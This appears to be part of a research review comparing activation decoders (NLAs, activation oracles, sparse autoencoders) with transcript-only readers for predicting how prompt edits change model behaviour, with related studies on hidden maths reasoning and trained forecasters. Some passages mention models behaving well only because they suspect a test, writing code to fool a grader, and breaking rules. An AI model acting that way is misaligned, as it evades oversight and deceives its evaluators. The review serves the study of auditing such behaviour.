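Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on the same claims with predictors from two other companies. These are the AUROCs:

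| Predictor's input | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the decoders made almost no difference. Gemini did much worse with the NLA and somewhat worse with the sparse autoencoder, perhaps because it gave their output too much weight.

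From the transcript alone, Opus 4.8 was right on 73 per cent of the true claims and 74 per cent of the false ones. The NLA mostly moved its answers towards "this edit will have no effect", which lowered its accuracy on true claims to 63 per cent and raised it on false ones to 81 per cent. Overall accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. The published shares of changed answers imply a similar loss with the sparse autoencoder and a loss of about 1 point with the oracle.

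The researchers tried to improve the decoders' results by varying the number of calls and tokens, and by having Claude Fable 5 optimise each decoder's prompts and settings overnight. They also tested Qwen3-8B as the target model, with and without written reasoning, and reran the Gemma test on all 4,433 unfiltered claims. No decoder beat the transcript in any of these tests.

### What the descriptions left out

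The decoders' output almost always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely described one as causing the other. When Opus 4.8 checked the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims, it found an explicit causal statement for only 3. Checking every token of the transcripts, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised the share only from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent.

Weaker clues were common, with at least one description supporting the claimed cause for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. The frequency of these clues alone predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only baseline on the same claims. Adding this frequency to the baseline changed the AUROC by only 0.001, so the clues seem to repeat information already in the transcript.

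Some descriptions did help the predictor, but others misled it. In the `randomNum` case, Karvonen and colleagues report that an NLA description mentioned "a random integer between min and max", which pointed the predictor to the parameter names. In another task, Gemma looked up the goals of a streaming channel called "xqc", although the user had not named a channel. The name was in the prompt only as a default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting eliminated the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had produced the name independently of the setting. It lowered its probability that changing the setting would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32. The descriptions may still have been accurate, since Gemma could have copied the name and also represented it as a streamer's.

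### Why planted secrets are easier

The same kinds of decoder had helped auditors find secrets that researchers had trained into models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations towards that subject. An auditor can therefore look for a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as "moon" when the prompt asks for a recipe. In the August study, however, the cause of the model's behaviour was usually a visible part of the prompt. The predictor had to work out which of many parts mattered, and a description that mentions all of them is little help.

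Karvonen and colleagues also question whether NLAs are needed to suggest causes. They took the four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, including the Russian answers to English questions, and described each behaviour without its cause. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, then each made ten attempts to guess the cause, with five guesses per attempt. In every case, the cause found with the NLA was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of the 10 attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally made the causes easier to guess.

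In a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers says that the test was fair and that the result is a reason to think less of these decoders. But he expects them to be most useful where editing the prompt can't answer the question. For example, finding out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test would require a version of the scenario that looks real, which is very hard to build if the scenario gives the model a chance to kill someone.

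The behaviours in the study were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Karvonen and colleagues think that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations. They still advise treating causal claims based on decoders as only suggestive. If a decoder indicates that a model regarded breaking a rule as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the rule had it thought otherwise, which is also a claim about what it would have done in a different situation. Most case studies in Anthropic's system cards also lack a comparison with a reader who sees only the transcript.

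### Did the mark cause the mistake?

In their black-square test, Bazzani and Mossing asked the same kind of question about a single, known cue. The square marked the right option in 30 questions and then a wrong option in a later one. They wanted to know whether Qwen3-8B got the later question wrong because of the square.

To label the cases, the researchers ran the last question five times with the square and five times without it. They called an error influenced if the model chose the marked option with the square but answered correctly without it, and uninfluenced if it gave the same wrong answer either way. They dropped questions where the model didn't give the same answer in at least four of the five runs, and kept 438 cases of each kind, matched on difficulty. Opus 4.8 then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled descriptions from other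 cases, and estimated the probability that the square had influenced the model.

The marks are the same in both kinds of case, so a description that only reports them can't show whether the square caused the error. A text-only reader could still do better than chance by judging which questions Qwen3-8B would get wrong anyway. In a different hint test by Karvonen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 detected 75 per cent of the cases where a hint had changed Qwen3-8B's answer from the transcripts alone, with 10 per cent false alarms. That test was easier because the unaffected answers were more often correct.

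The NLA's score may have stopped rising early in training because the activation was taken before the model had read all the options, except when the square was next to the last option. Decoding the activation at the last token before the answer would be a useful comparison.

### Maths without written reasoning

A decoder could also show the steps by which a model reaches an answer it gives immediately. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on 4,913 mathematics problems, decoding the activation at the colon after "Answer". An NLA passed if any of five descriptions mentioned a plausible method. This standard is lenient because a verbalizer that detects the type of problem can describe a suitable method even if the model didn't use it.

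They compare this test to one in *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026), which graded the descriptions in more detail. Hu and Greenblatt gave three open-weight models about 900 competition problems and told them to answer immediately. To improve performance, they included ten solved examples in each prompt and stated the problem five times. They then ran each model's public NLA on the last token before the answer. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether each description predicted the model's answer, gave a method and intermediate values, and connected them coherently. For wrong answers, the graders also looked for the mistake.

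They conclude that NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal such reasoning. One of the best descriptions was for a problem in which Gemma-3-27B had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Most descriptions were much less coherent, and many listed several methods and numbers that had nothing to do with the problem. Only 2 of the descriptions for Gemma's 763 wrong answers explained the mistake fairly clearly.

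Even the good descriptions may be confabulated. A verbalizer that recovers the problem and guesses the answer can invent the steps between them. If a description contained real details of the reasoning, it should allow a better reconstruction of the activation than an invented one would. Hu and Greenblatt found that the descriptions did no better than confabulation could reasonably achieve. Confabulation is also a concern with an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. Given activations from a problem's text, it sometimes wrote out a correct solution even though the target model had got the problem wrong.

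One of the two clear mistakes shows why controls matter. Gemma had to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite (not prime). The right answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. Hu and Greenblatt removed this idea from the description and steered Gemma with the difference between the original and edited versions. Gemma then gave the right answer.

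The evidence that they had found the cause is weaker than it looks. Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer. Such corrections worked on 11 of the 65 promising problems they tried, and vectors taken at random from other problems worked on 10. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from disturbing the activation, whatever vector is used.

Many of these problems were also too hard for the models. Gemma solved about 15 per cent of them, so it may often have guessed, with no reasoning for a decoder to find. Hu and Greenblatt therefore concentrated on the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma solved 45. The layer the NLA decodes may also have been too early. Linear probes at that layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better than always guessing "1", while probes at the last layer were right about 80 per cent of the time. Hu and Greenblatt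 fitted these probes on little data, so this is only tentative evidence that Gemma had not yet reached an answer by the earlier layer.

### Training a model to forecast behaviour

A model can also learn to forecast behaviour directly, without first producing an explanation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained copies of a reasoning model to predict, from one transcript, how likely the target model is to give the same answer if it runs again and how much deleting each part of the prompt would reduce that likelihood.

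The training labels came from ten runs on each original prompt and ten on each shortened one. For the planet question, if the model normally answered (C) but never did without the expert's sentence, that sentence would score 1.

They compared the trained forecasters with two much larger models that read the same transcripts but had no training on the target's behaviour. The scores are Spearman correlations, which measure how well the forecasts rank the cases (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ranking). With Qwen3.5-2B as the target model, the results were:

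| Forecaster | Effect of deleting part of the prompt | Same answer on a new run |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the target | 0.653 | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.417 | 0.224 |

The trained forecaster receives only text, so it is also a transcript-only predictor, but one trained on many examples of the target's behaviour. The text therefore allows much better forecasts than an untrained reader makes, and a decoder that beats an untrained reader may not beat a trained one. The trained forecaster's advantage was smaller on claims about whether a hint had changed the answer of another target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, where the best trained forecaster scored 0.800 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.768.

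Levy and colleagues conclude that written reasoning contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their tests on OLMo support this for repeated answers, where removing the reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316. For deletions, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so nearly all of that forecast could come from the prompt and the answer.

They also kept the target model's weights fixed and trained only a small network on its activations, much like a probe. The correlation for deletions was 0.245. A small network can evidently extract some information about the effects of edits from the activations, but far less than a fully trained copy could get from the text.

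Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect them. After training, Qwen3-8B did about as well as Opus 4.8 on claims from new investigations. Llama-3.1-8B did just as well as Qwen3-8B when trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. This suggests that neither model used special access to its own internal state. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on hints, and nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

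### Missing, unrewarded or already visible

The activation may not contain the answer to a question about an edited prompt. A model computes its activations from the prompt it receives, and this doesn't obviously require computing how it would respond to a different one. In the planet example, an activation could encode the expert and the letter (C) without encoding that the model would have chosen (B) if nobody had mentioned an expert. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this explanation for the flat scores on the black-square test.

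A flat score could also mean that the NLA omits something the activation contains. One could check this by fitting a probe to activations from the 876 labelled cases and giving a text-only model the same training examples. If the probe did better on new cases, the activations would contain usable information that the text-only model had missed. If it did not, the information might still be at another token, or in a form that the probe can't use.

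Alternatively, training may not reward the NLA for reporting the information. This explanation fits the maths test better, because scores eventually fell even as the reconstructions improved. The decline appeared in an average over 12 training runs, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one NLA. It may still be misleading, because the test gives credit for any plausible method, so the decline could partly reflect fewer lucky guesses.

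Karvonen and colleagues propose training a verbalizer on the measured effects of edits, which would be the direct test. They trained some oracles on additional synthetic data and saw no gain, but that data was not about the effects of edits. The test would need a text-only model with the same training for comparison, since training alone improves forecasts considerably.

The transcript may also already reveal whatever the decoder reports. The clues that added only 0.001 to the AUROC are good evidence for this, but redundancy doesn't explain why the decoders failed to correct the baseline's mistakes. In the test on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning, Karvonen and colleagues looked separately at claims the baseline had given a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The baseline's AUROC was 0.78 on these claims, against 0.87 on the full set, and the decoders still didn't help. But nobody knows how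 much better a predictor could do without running the edits.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could use the paired copies from the earlier oracle example, one trained to defer to experts and one to ignore them. They could collect transcripts in which both copies answer (C), so that someone reading only the text can't tell which copy would change its answer if the expert's sentence were deleted. If a decoder trained on the effects of edits could tell but an ordinary NLA could not, the problem would be the NLA's training. If an ordinary NLA succeeded here but added nothing on real conversations, the transcripts of those conversations probably already contain the useful clues. If the decoder trained on edits also failed, the activations it received probably don't contain the answer in a form it can use.
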